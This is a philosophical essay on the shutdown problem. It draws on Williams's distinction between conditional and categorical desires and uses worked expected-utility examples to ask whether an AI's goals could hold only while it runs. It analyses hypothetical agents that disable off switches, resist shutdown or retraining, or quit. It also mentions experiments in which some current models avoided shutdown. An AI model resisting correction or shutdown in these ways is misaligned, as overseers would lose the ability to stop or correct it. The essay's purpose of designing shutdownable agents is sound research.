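# Conditional and Categorical Desires: Could an AI's Goals Hold Only While It Is Running?

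## Williams's two kinds of desire, and why an AI might avoid being switched off

The English philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished conditional from categorical desires in "The Makropulos Case", a 1973 essay on death and immortality. A conditional desire depends on the assumption that one will be alive, and it concerns what that life should be like. A categorical desire does not depend on this assumption, so it can give a person a reason to stay alive. Williams used the distinction to explain why death is a misfortune for most people.

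The distinction also matters for AI safety. Many researchers expect that an AI system with a goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue that goal once it is off. If the system's goals held only while it was running, that reason might disappear. The system would pursue its goals for as long as it ran, but would have no stake in whether it kept running. Whether such goals are coherent, and whether anyone could train them into a real system without making it useless, are open questions. Other proposals for keeping a system from resisting shutdown include compensating it for shutdown in units of its own goal, giving it no preference between longer and shorter runs, making shutdown itself its goal, and teaching it to defer to people who ask it to stop.

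### Desires that suppose one is alive

Williams was replying to Epicurus and his followers, among them the Roman poet Lucretius, who held that death is nothing to us and that fear of it is confused. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman reconstructs Williams's reply as starting from desire in general. Someone who desires something has, to that extent, a reason to resist whatever would prevent them from getting it, and death would prevent them from getting many things they want.

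Not every desire gives a person a reason to go on living. Gorman's example is a wish to go on wearing youthful clothes in one's nineties. A person can hold that wish firmly without it giving them a reason to reach ninety. The wish to be free of pain is similar, since nobody lives in order to be free of pain. Both are conditional desires. Wanting to finish a novel and wanting to see one's children grow up are stock examples of categorical desires. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, describe categorical desires as the ones that get a person out of bed in the morning and make the thought of suicide seem absurd.

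Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, credits the philosopher Connie Rosati with the observation that people can desire the same thing in either way. An author may want to finish her book if she is alive to do so and not mind otherwise, or she may want to stay alive so that she can finish it. So nobody can tell from the description of a task, such as "fetch the coffee" or "prove the theorem", whether a machine's goal to perform it would be conditional or categorical.

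The youthful clothes are a better model of a conditional desire than the desire for oxygen, a common but misleading illustration that Pereira and Timmerman give as a model case. People want oxygen because they need it to stay alive, and they want to stay alive for the sake of other things, so the desire serves survival. A machine that wanted electricity in the same way would be protecting its own existence, which is the behaviour that conditional goals are meant to remove.

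Williams argues that some desires must be categorical by considering a person who foresees some great evil, contemplates suicide, and decides to go on living. Gorman quotes the fullest version of the argument from a later essay, "Persons, Character and Morality". Suppose the desire that led to this decision were conditional, like the wish about clothes. It would matter only if he were going to be alive, which is what he is trying to decide, just as a preference for window seats matters only if one is going to travel. So the desire that moved him cannot have been conditional on his being alive, because, as Williams puts it, "it settles the question of whether he is going to be alive".

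The argument shows only that anyone who decides by reasoning to go on living has at least one categorical desire, which Williams allows may be quite vague. It does not show that everybody has one, or that every possible agent must. According to Mitchell-Yellin, Williams thought the bare wish to stay alive was not enough by itself and had to be filled out by a desire for something else. In ordinary people, a cluster of projects fills it out, and a person can lose one of them and still have reason to live. Gorman doubts that the two definitions divide desires as cleanly as Williams supposed, but thinks the intuitive contrast is clear enough to use.

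Williams concluded that only a person's categorical desires give them reason to regard death as a misfortune and avoid it. Michael Green's *Notes for December 5*, written for a 2013 philosophy course at Pomona College, describe a person with only conditional desires as "very close to indifference between living and dying". Green gives the example of pain, which one can avoid by living a painless life or by being dead, so the desire to avoid it hardly favours either.

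"Very close" to indifference is the right phrase, because someone who counts death as a way of getting what he wants, namely no pain, has a faint reason to prefer death whenever the life ahead holds any pain. Exact indifference needs a different account, on which death cancels the desire and so neither satisfies nor frustrates it. The distinction may seem fussy in a human case, but it would matter in a machine that acted on faint reasons.

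Green also records a disagreement among his students. One suggested that people might do well to shed their categorical desires, since those who have nothing to live for have nothing to fear from death. Others replied that the cure was worse than the disease. For a person that reply is hard to resist, but the makers of a machine might be glad to build one with nothing to live for. (Williams's better-known claim, that an immortal would eventually run out of categorical desires and find life unbearably dull, raises separate issues.)

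### Preferences, utilities and goals

The technical vocabulary for an AI's goals starts from choices, so it can be used without assuming that machines want things. An agent is anything that picks between options, and it prefers X to Y if it dependably picks X when it could have either. If its preferences are orderly enough, an observer can represent them with utilities, which are numbers attached to outcomes. Outcomes the agent prefers get larger numbers, and the risks it will run for an outcome determine how much larger.

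Acts often have uncertain results. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes it like this:

EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

Here W is a way the world might turn out, D(W) is how well that world satisfies the agent's desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of that world supposing the agent does A. An expected-utility maximiser always picks an act with the highest total.

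Attributing a goal to a chess program in this sense only summarises which moves it picks and what they tend to bring about. Gallow raises, but sets aside, the question of why a clever system should need desires at all, given that so much existing technology performs tasks without any. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that philosophers also dispute whether goal-maximisation is a good model of artificial agents. We can ask what an agent would do if it behaved like a maximiser without settling either question. An "instrumental reason" is a reason to do something because it helps to achieve something else.

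### The shutdown problem

The computer scientist Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of a broader one. They wanted agents that would tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off, would not deceive or manipulate the programmers, would tend to repair broken safety measures, and would preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as they developed. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed this to the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The difficulty is meeting all of these conditions together. A program that does nothing would never resist being shut down, but it also wouldn't pursue any goals competently.

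Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions were about to lead to disaster might do well to encourage people to stop it. But without the ban, an agent that preferred to be off could switch itself off as soon as it was given work, or misbehave until somebody pressed the button.

Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument for why an AI might avoid being switched off in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Using an approach from microeconomics, he argued that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently will try to improve itself, protect its goal from alteration, acquire resources and avoid destruction or shutdown. Nobody needs to program these tendencies in, because they follow from rational pursuit of nearly any goal. A disabled system, for example, makes no further progress towards its goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) retells this reasoning.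 In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, and paired it with the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that outsiders cannot guess what a very intelligent machine will ultimately pursue, but can be fairly confident that it will want to survive.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the more everyday example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though it has no fear of death and no interest in power.

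A little arithmetic shows what the reason consists of. Give the arrival of the coffee a utility of 1 and its non-arrival 0. Let q be the chance that someone presses the off switch before the robot gets back, r the chance that the robot succeeds if it keeps running, and s the chance that the coffee arrives anyway after the robot has shut down. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is (1 − q)r + qs. If it disables the switch, its expected utility is r. Disabling the switch therefore gains it

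q(r − s).

Suppose q is 0.3, r is 0.9 and s is 0. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.63 and disabling it is worth 0.9, a gain of 0.27. A maximiser will disable the switch unless doing so has other drawbacks that total at least 0.27. If there are no other drawbacks, any positive gain is enough.

In Williams's terms, anyone who reasons like this treats the robot's goal as categorical. The robot's utility depends on whether the coffee arrives, so an empty cup is as much a failure when the robot has been switched off as when it runs and spills the coffee. Williams took the same step from goal to survival for human beings, holding that whoever desires something has reason to resist what would prevent them from getting it. A conditional version of the goal would be to fetch the coffee if still running, and an empty cup after shutdown need not count as a failure of that goal.

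However, a categorical goal gives a reason to survive only where survival helps achieve it. If a second robot is ready to take over and is just as reliable, s equals r and the first robot gains nothing by disabling its switch. If the second robot is better, with s at 0.95, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.915 against 0.9 for disabling it, so the first robot has a slight reason to leave the switch working. Its goal is still categorical, and coffee matters to it just as much, but achieving the goal no longer depends on its own survival. Human projects vary in the same way. Someone who longs to see her children grow up has to be alive to see it, whereas someone devoted to a political cause might find that younger activists would manage perfectly well without her.

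So it matters whether the robot's goal is that someone fetches the coffee or that the robot itself does. A successor can't achieve the second goal for it. Training may not distinguish the two goals, because the robot that earns the reward in training is normally also the one that fetches the coffee. A successor that would fetch the coffee may also be rarer than the example implies. People often shut a system down because they dislike what it is doing and replace it with something that will do otherwise, which puts s back near zero.

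Thornley has proved a more general result that does not depend on which goals are common. He makes six assumptions about the agent, most of them standard conditions on preference and planning. An agent that meets them will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed, it will reliably press the button itself. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

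### Challenges to the instrumental argument

Bostrom argues that because survival or resources would help with a wide range of goals, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Several critics reject this inference. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of what he would have to give up in the attempt. Whether an agent will seek something depends on the drawbacks, risks and alternatives as well as on its usefulness.

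Critics and defenders have both tried to give "a wide range of goals" an exact meaning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a "random agent", an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if a random agent is likely to choose the options that serve it. Gallow uses a similar device and gets results that are awkward for Bostrom. He imagines an agent whose desires we know very little about. We expect no possible world to suit it better than any other, we think its satisfaction is no more likely to be a given amount above the average than the same amount below it, and we learn nothing about its attitude to one world from its attitude to another. He proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent's desires are exactly as likely to favour the first as the second. If its only options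 are to disable the button or leave it alone, it is therefore equally likely to favour either.

With more options, or a series of decisions, some biases do appear. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that open up more choices later. For example, an agent might be able either to take today's prize and end the game, or to wait and later choose its favourite of the remaining prizes. Today's prize is unlikely to beat all of the others, so the agent will probably wait.

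Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. In his counterexample, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more options later, an agent with random desires will probably play.

A defender can answer that the roulette game is unusual, because Gallow has set it up so that the safe option also closes off later choices. In the usual shutdown case, shutdown closes them off, so by Gallow's own result the agent is biased towards staying on (he grants that the biases may overlap in particular decisions). It is less clear how strong this effect is. Gallow also observes that a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by living than by dying, so the biases can work against each other.

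The larger question is why anyone should care about random desires, since developers train AIs on tasks rather than choosing their goals at random. Gallow concedes that a system trained for a task is more likely to end up with a desire to perform it than with any of the countless other desires it might have had. He offers this as a reason to doubt Bostrom's picture of unpredictable machines, but it also seems to strengthen the case that an AI would avoid being switched off, because shutdown interrupts tasks. The coffee robot argument requires only that the goal of fetching coffee favours survival, not that most conceivable goals do.

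Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues against the idea that an act can simply "promote" a goal. The natural account is that an act promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it, but this requires a baseline, and Sharadin shows that the obvious ones fail. If the baseline is doing nothing, for example, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet it clearly does for a job applicant who will get the post only if he does nothing. Sharadin proposes instead that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Instrumental reasons are then comparative too, so they are always reasons to do one thing rather than another.

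Sharadin applies this to acquiring resources. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire vast resources rather than none, but that reason is harmless unless those are the only two options. A reason to acquire vast resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. For example, an agent that only wants a stick of gum has no reason to prefer a million dollars to one dollar, since either will buy it.

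Sharadin does not work through the case of survival, and the point transfers less well there. A moderate amount of resources is usually enough for a task. With an off switch, the natural comparison is between disabling it and leaving it alone, and that comparison is dangerous because a great many tasks favour disabling it. The warning to count all the alternatives still applies. If the robot could finish before anyone reached the switch, or hand the order to a colleague, it might have little or no reason to disable the switch *rather than* do one of those things.

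*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes a different item on Omohundro's list, the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is never instrumentally irrational, because it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Before the change it is doing what the goal requires, and after the change the goal is no longer its own.

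A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers with a case adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and the wall will never be blue. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press, because she still has the goal then and is choosing something that will prevent its achievement. Southan replies in the same discussion that an agent may use its present goal to look ahead and still regard the goal's failure as irrelevant in a future in which it no longer has that goal.

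Southan and his co-authors discuss only the preservation of goals. The same reasoning could be applied to survival, because an agent that is off has no goals and so never neglects a goal while it has it. That argument resembles Epicurus's on death, and the critic's answer resembles Williams's: the desire I have now gives me a reason now to resist what would defeat it, whether or not I will exist to regret the loss. Williams's answer looks right for agents with categorical goals. Southan's suggestion that a goal might stop mattering when the agent stops having it seems to fit a different sort of goal better, one that is close to conditional.

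The objection with the most practical consequence comes from Thorstad (2026), who argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have more than one goal. He remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, the fact that staying on would help with one goal doesn't show that an agent would resist being switched off if its goals also include respect for what people want. In the coffee case, a robot that assigned a penalty of more than 0.27 to defying its owner would leave the switch alone. It would also violate the assumption that Thornley's theorem relies on, since it would care about the tampering itself.

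Thorstad adds that those who fear catastrophe need an even stronger premise, that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe, which would itself thwart many goals. He thinks neither the general argument nor experiments in which some current models have avoided shutdown adequately support that premise.

Defenders of the instrumental argument can accept much of this. The argument does not prove that every agent will resist being switched off, and Thorstad is right that a claim about human extinction needs more support. But an agent that quietly evades correction in ordinary work already fails by Thornley's standard, even if it never threatens human extinction. The appeal to other goals also works only if the agent has those goals and they carry enough weight. A fixed penalty of 0.27 deters a robot with one cup to deliver. If the robot expects to deliver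 a thousand cups, and their utilities add up, the gain from disabling the switch grows roughly a thousandfold while the penalty stays the same.

Thornley works on the problem because he thinks full alignment, where an agent always does what people want, would be hard to achieve. Thorstad replies that imperfect obedience is a long way from ignoring an urgent plea to stop. How far depends on what training puts into such systems, which the philosophical argument doesn't address. If an AI's goal were conditional on its running, avoiding shutdown would bring no gain by the standard of that goal, so its other goals would not have to outweigh one.

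## Four ways to make a goal depend on the agent's still running

Suppose a builder wants a machine's goal to lapse when the machine stops, and writes it as "make paperclips, if I am running". This could mean at least four things. The machine might aim both to be running and to make clips. It might aim either to be off or to make clips. It might want clips only on condition that it is running, so that stopping counts as neither success nor failure. Or it might compare its options only in the futures where it keeps running. These goals lead to different behaviour, and a machine with the second goal may do best by switching itself off.

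### An agent that can allow shutdown, resist it or quit

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows the shutdown, it makes one clip at the first step and is probably off by the second. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but is probably still on at the second, when it can make two. The table adds an option that isn't in Thornley's example, in which the agent quits before making anything.

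| Option | Off by the second step | Still on at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 clip (probability 0.9) | 1 + 2 = 3 clips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 clips (probability 0.1) | 0 + 2 = 2 clips (probability 0.9) |
| Quit | 0 clips (certain) | cannot happen |

An ordinary maximiser works out the expected number of clips:

Allow: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2

Resist: (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8

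Quit: 0

So the agent resists, even though in either column resisting leaves it one clip worse off than allowing shutdown. It resists only because doing so makes the right-hand column, where the totals are higher, nine times as likely. If the agent had no stake in staying on, that advantage should disappear and only the lost clip should matter.

The condition that the agent is running has to be part of what the agent wants. It isn't enough that the agent wants clips whenever it is running, because any machine with a goal has that goal whenever it is running, including the coffee robot that disables its off switch. Ferrero's *Conditional Intentions* (2009) distinguishes conditions on whether someone comes to have an intention from conditions that are part of the content of an intention they already have. Ordinary speech often makes the condition part of the content of a desire. For example,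 von Fintel and Pasternak's *Attitudes, aboutness, and indirect restriction* discusses the sentence "If Laura becomes a zombie, she wants you to shoot her", which most naturally describes Laura's wishes, not the zombie's.

Even a condition inside the goal can be of the wrong type. Ferrero's example is Donna Elvira in Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, who sings that if she finds the traitor and he does not return to her, she will tear his heart out. Finding him is what Ferrero calls an enabling condition, something that must hold for her to be able to act at all, so she has a reason to look for him. His failure to return is a restrictive condition, which only limits the cases in which she means to act, so her plan gives her no reason to keep him away.

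Ferrero counts being alive among the enabling conditions of every action. So "I will make clips if I am running" is easy to read as "I will make clips, and I need to be running to do that", and an agent with that goal has the usual reason to protect itself. A conditional desire in Williams's sense has to treat running as a restrictive condition instead, as Elvira treats Don Giovanni's failure to return.

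### Running and making clips

The first goal is to be on at the second step and make clips then. Allowing shutdown gives the agent a 0.1 chance of achieving this, resisting gives it 0.9, and quitting gives it none. If the agent instead counts clips, but only in lives that reach the second step, allowing scores 0.3, resisting 1.8 and quitting 0. Adding survival to the goal in this way gives the agent a stronger reason to survive, because a clip made before an early shutdown no longer counts. Resisting now beats allowing shutdown by 1.5 clips, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary maximiser.

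A goal of having two things together is easy to mistake for a conditional goal. In the blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), Richard Chappell recalls a student's example of a desire for tea on condition that there is sugar. Chappell thinks this is more plausibly an unconditional desire for tea and sugar together, because running out of sugar thwarts it. His test is whether going without the thing desired is in some way bad from the person's own point of view. A machine rewarded in training only when it finishes the job and is still on at the end might well learn an unconditional goal of doing both.

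### Being off or making clips

Logic textbooks treat "if" as the material conditional, which makes "If A, B" false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. One well-known objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), is that this makes "If she touched the wire, she got a shock" true whenever she didn't touch the wire. Similarly, it makes "If I am on at the second step, I make clips then" true whenever the agent is off at that step.

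Thornley's agent always makes clips when it reaches the second step, so all three options would certainly satisfy this goal and it would have no reason to choose between them. But suppose its machinery jams one time in ten. The goal now fails only if the agent is on and the machinery jams. Allowing shutdown satisfies the goal with probability 0.99, resisting with probability 0.91, and quitting with certainty, so the agent quits. An agent with more reliable machinery would gain less by quitting, but any chance of a jam is reason enough to quit if quitting has no downside.

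The encyclopedia entry notes a related oddity about belief. On the textbook meaning of "if", a conditional is likely to be true whenever its "if" clause is unlikely, so someone who doubts that the Republicans will win an election must think it likely that if they win, they will double income tax. A person can't do much with that odd belief, but an agent that controls whether it survives can make a goal of the form "if I survive, achieve this" almost certain to succeed by making its survival unlikely.

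Ferrero discusses a human case of the same thing. A nurse intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive, and on the textbook meaning she could carry out that intention by killing him. Ferrero doesn't think this odd result settles the matter, because a defender can reply that the nurse's professional duties rule out the killing, even though her intention by itself permits it. That reply may work for nurses, but a machine whose only goal is the conditional one has no other duties to restrain it.

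Ferrero's own objection is that carrying out an intention is an achievement. Under the textbook meaning, the nurse can carry out her intention equally well by changing the dressing or by making sure that no dressing needs changing, and she succeeds without doing anything if the patient dies in the night. Ferrero thinks she can carry it out only by changing the dressing while the patient is alive. If the patient dies, the intention becomes moot, meaning that it no longer applies, and the nurse has to work out afresh what to do.

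### Desires that lapse

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley defended a similar view of desire in "Desires" (*Mind*, 2008). Most philosophers have treated a desire as a relation between a person and one proposition, satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. McDaniel and Bradley relate the person to two propositions, the object of the desire and its condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied or frustrated in the usual way. Otherwise it is cancelled, and so neither satisfied nor frustrated. An ordinary desire has a condition that always holds.

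Chappell gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if one still feels like it. If the appetite passes and no ice cream arrives, the earlier desire has not been thwarted. McDaniel and Bradley compare such cases to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition isn't met.

McDaniel and Bradley's main argument concerns people who lose a desire before they can act on it. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, reconstructs it with a man called Tom, who wants to eat and then stops wanting to. The one-proposition view implies that his earlier desire is satisfied if he eats anyway, to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley think both verdicts are plainly wrong.

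Other philosophers, including Stephen Schiffer and Ingmar Persson, had tried to handle such cases by making the desire's content conditional. On this view, Tom wants it to be true that he eats if he still wants to. McDaniel and Bradley offer counterexamples to many versions of this proposal, but their deeper objection applies to all of them. Any proposition is either true or false, so whichever one is the content, Tom's desire must be either satisfied or frustrated when he goes to bed.

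Putting the condition inside the content of Tom's desire causes different problems depending on how we read "if". If his desire is to be hungry and eat, losing his appetite frustrates it. If its content is a material conditional, losing his appetite satisfies it. On theories such as Robert Stalnaker's, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true or false according to what happens in the most similar situation where the clause is true. Tom's desire would then be satisfied or frustrated depending on whether he would have eaten if he had been hungry. McDaniel and Bradley avoid these results by making the condition a separate part of the desire, outside its content.

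Tom's case also raises the question of what the condition should be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described some desires as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". For example, someone may want to go swimming when the moon rises, but only if they still feel like it then. Parfit contrasts this with the desire that another person's life go well, a dead person's wish that their estate go to charity, and a child's desire to become a poet. He thinks a desire like the one to swim "can obviously be ignored once past", but that there is no such general reason to ignore the others.

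Suppose engineers retrain a clip-making agent to make staples. If its original goal depended only on its still running, it would fail by that goal after retraining, because it would be running but making no clips. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the retraining beforehand. A goal of Parfit's type, which depends on the agent's still having it, would lapse on retraining. It would also lapse at shutdown, assuming that a machine that is off has no goals. Soares and colleagues wanted agents that would tolerate both alteration and shutdown, and only a goal of Parfit's type would make them tolerate both.

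Such a goal is harder to define, though. Tom's desire is conditional on his still having that same desire, so the account refers back to itself. McDaniel and Bradley recognise this and offer a more complicated analysis. The condition "I am running" avoids the problem because it doesn't mention the goal.

Shaw thinks that Tom's case doesn't call for a third category, because people use "satisfied" in several senses. It may mean that what the person wanted has come about, or that the desire, as a state of mind, has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends when we eat. When Tom eats out of politeness, what he wanted has come about, but his hunger had already gone and so could not end in the normal way. The verdicts conflict only if we mix up the senses. On this account, the desire of Parfit's swimmer differs from a wish about one's own funeral because it stops giving anyone a reason to act once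 it has passed, whereas the funeral wish can still give an executor a reason after one's death.

Shaw does not claim to prove that cancelled desires are impossible, and allows that McDaniel and Bradley's theory may still be useful for solving other puzzles. If Shaw is right, human appetites are poor evidence that anyone has a goal that can be cancelled, and it would be risky to assume that a trained machine will have one by default. A designer can still specify a goal with three possible results, whatever the truth about Tom.

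Shaw also repeats a joke Wittgenstein made against Bertrand Russell's view that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. If Wittgenstein wanted an apple and somebody punched him in the stomach and took away his appetite, then on Russell's view he had wanted the punch all along. A designer who measured a machine's success by whether it had any unfulfilled goals left would be making a similar mistake, since the machine that quits would have none.

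*Desires with Presuppositions* argues that some desires that seem to be cancelled are only outweighed. McDaniel and Bradley had suggested that the desire for a friend, Bob, to be happy is conditional on his happiness not costing a billion lives. Chappell replies that he would still want Bob to be happy in that case, but would want more to avoid the deaths. Bradley agreed in the comments that outweighing was the better account of that case. A machine could also accept shutdown because its goal is outweighed or because it is cancelled. If respect for its owner only outweighs its interest in clips, it may resist once enough clips are at stake, whereas if shutdown cancels the goal, the number of clips makes no difference.

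Another of Chappell's posts, *Theorizing about desire* (2008), reports a more general doubt from the philosopher Liz Harman. She suggests that many apparently conditional desires, such as a child's desire to be a fireman, are unconditional desires that the child hasn't thought through. The child takes for granted that he will still want to be a fireman when he grows up. Chappell answers that treating the desire as conditional explains why the adult isn't harmed by having become something else, and asks what the alternative would explain. Harman's suggestion may describe machines better than children. If nobody ever interrupted a machine during training, its training could have left open whether an interruption counts as failure.

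### Why cancelled desires don't settle the choice

Suppose a designer manages to build an agent whose goal is cancelled if the agent is off by the second step. The agent still has to choose between Allow and Resist. Allow gives it a 0.9 chance of a cancelled goal and a 0.1 chance of three clips. Resist gives it a 0.1 chance of a cancelled goal and a 0.9 chance of two clips. The agent prefers three clips to two, but McDaniel and Bradley's account doesn't rank a cancelled goal against either. The agent therefore can't calculate the expected utility of either option, since that requires a number for every outcome.

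People with conditional intentions can take any attitude to the condition. Ferrero's example is Masetto, another character in the opera, who intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, Zerlina. Masetto would much rather Don Giovanni never tried, and he can consistently try to prevent it while staying ready to act if he fails. Someone else with the same intention might hope for an excuse to hit Don Giovanni. Whether a person tries to bring about the condition or prevent it depends on their other preferences.

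Chappell similarly asks how a conditional desire for chocolate, given a craving, differs from a preference for having the craving and getting chocolate over having the craving and not getting it. Bradley replies that desire involves something "warmer" than preference, more like an urge. One of the comments suggests that a conditional desire might also imply that the person would rather satisfy it than have it cancelled. An agent that preferred making clips to having its goal cancelled would again have a reason to stay on, so a conditional goal can't include that preference if cancelling it is to remove the reason for self-preservation.

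Making the goal depend on the agent's probably being on doesn't help either. *Probabilistic Antecedents and Conditional Attitudes* (Lennertz 2021) considers attitudes like intending to go to a baseball game if a certain pitcher is likely to play. An agent might similarly aim to make clips if it is likely to be on at the second step. But Resist makes that likely and Allow makes it unlikely, so the agent would be choosing whether the condition holds. It would still need a way to compare the case where its goal applies with the case where the goal has lapsed.

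So the idea of a cancelled desire needs a rule for choice under risk. An obvious rule is to leave the cancelled outcomes out of the sum. If the agent does this and changes nothing else, Allow scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and Resist scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent resists. Leaving a term out of a sum is the same as setting it to zero, so the agent treats being off as exactly as good as running and making no clips.

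The comparison with bets supports the same conclusion. When a race is called off, bettors get their money back and neither win nor lose. But a refund is worth less to them than winning and more than losing, and they compare it with what they expect from the race. A bettor who expects to win therefore has a reason to make sure the race goes ahead, and one who expects to lose has a reason to hope it is called off.

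### Scoring a shut-down life at zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised mathematical model of a perfectly general learner. AIXI is too demanding for any computer to run, but researchers can use it to prove theorems about intelligent agents. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its actions to maximise expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

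The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies, after which it receives nothing and does nothing. If the probabilities add up to 0.7, the chance of death is 0.3. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero at every step. Nobody has to program in that zero, because the missing probability adds nothing to the agent's expected reward.

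How the agent treats death then depends on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues consider a version that knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available, because zero is the best score it can get. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

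This is surprising because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the choices of a standard reward-seeking agent whose probabilities add up to one. It makes a difference here because the score for death stays the same.

Suppose, for example, that the paperclip agent's reward at each step is the number of clips it makes minus 3. Allowing shutdown gives −2 if the agent stops after one step and −3 if it runs for two, for an expected total of −2.1. Resisting gives −3 or −4, for an expected total of −3.9. Quitting gives 0, so the agent quits, whereas before the change it would have resisted. Yet for any given length of life, the change does not affect whether allowing or resisting shutdown is better, or by how much.

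Scoring a shut-down life at zero doesn't make a goal conditional. A desire about what one's life should be like, supposing that one is alive, compares only ways of living. Subtracting 3 from the reward at every step doesn't affect those comparisons, so it wouldn't make an agent with only such desires switch from resisting shutdown to quitting. The zero adds a comparison between being off and running, and the agent's rewards determine which one scores higher.

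A different fixed score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the agent gives the value *c* to being off by the second step, whatever it has made by then. Its expected scores are:

Allow: 0.3 + 0.9*c*

Resist: 1.8 + 0.1*c*

Quit: *c*

The agent resists the shutdown if *c* is below 1.875, quits if *c* is above 3, and allows the shutdown only if *c* is in between. The goal of running *and* making clips corresponds to a *c* of zero. The goal of being off *or* making clips sets *c* to the value of complete success, so quitting is at least as good as anything the agent could do by staying on.

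With a *c* of 2, the agent would behave well on this job. But suppose the next job offers twenty clips at the second step instead of two. The agent now allows shutdown only if *c* is between 19.875 and 21, so with a *c* of 2 it resists. A *c* of 20 would suit the new job but make the agent quit the old one. The right score depends on what the agent can expect to achieve by running, which changes between jobs and during each one.

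Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent that wants to die could act as a tripwire against runaway improvement, because it would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. Nobody would have to specify or enforce the point at which it should stop. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

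### Counting only the futures in which the agent runs

The remaining way to deal with cancelled outcomes is to leave them out and then rescale the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one. This gives the conditional expected utility of an act A, supposing that the agent stays on:

V(A) = Σ U(W) · P_A(W | on)

Here U(W) is the utility of the outcome W, and P_A(W | on) is the probability of W given that the agent does A and stays on. This equals the probability that W occurs and the agent stays on, divided by the probability that it stays on. The calculation is (0.1 × 3) / 0.1 = 3 for Allow and (0.9 × 2) / 0.9 = 2 for Resist, so the agent allows the shutdown. The probability of staying on cancels out, so Resist's higher chance of survival no longer counts in its favor, and resisting yields one clip fewer.

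Unlike the agent that scores death at zero, this one makes the same choice when its rewards are shifted. Subtracting 3 from the reward at each of the two steps gives −3 for Allow and −4 for Resist, so it still allows the shutdown.

The condition must require the agent to be on throughout the period when somebody might switch it off. If it requires only that the agent be on at the first step, Allow and Resist both meet it with certainty, so the rescaling has no effect. The totals go back to 1.2 for Allow and 1.8 for Resist, and the agent resists.

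Quitting has no conditional expected utility. The agent cannot quit and also be on at the second step, so the calculation divides zero by zero. A designer would have to specify how the agent should treat an option whose value is undefined. Assigning it zero would be a mistake, since quitting would then beat every other option whenever the other scores were negative, as it did for the agent that scored death at zero.

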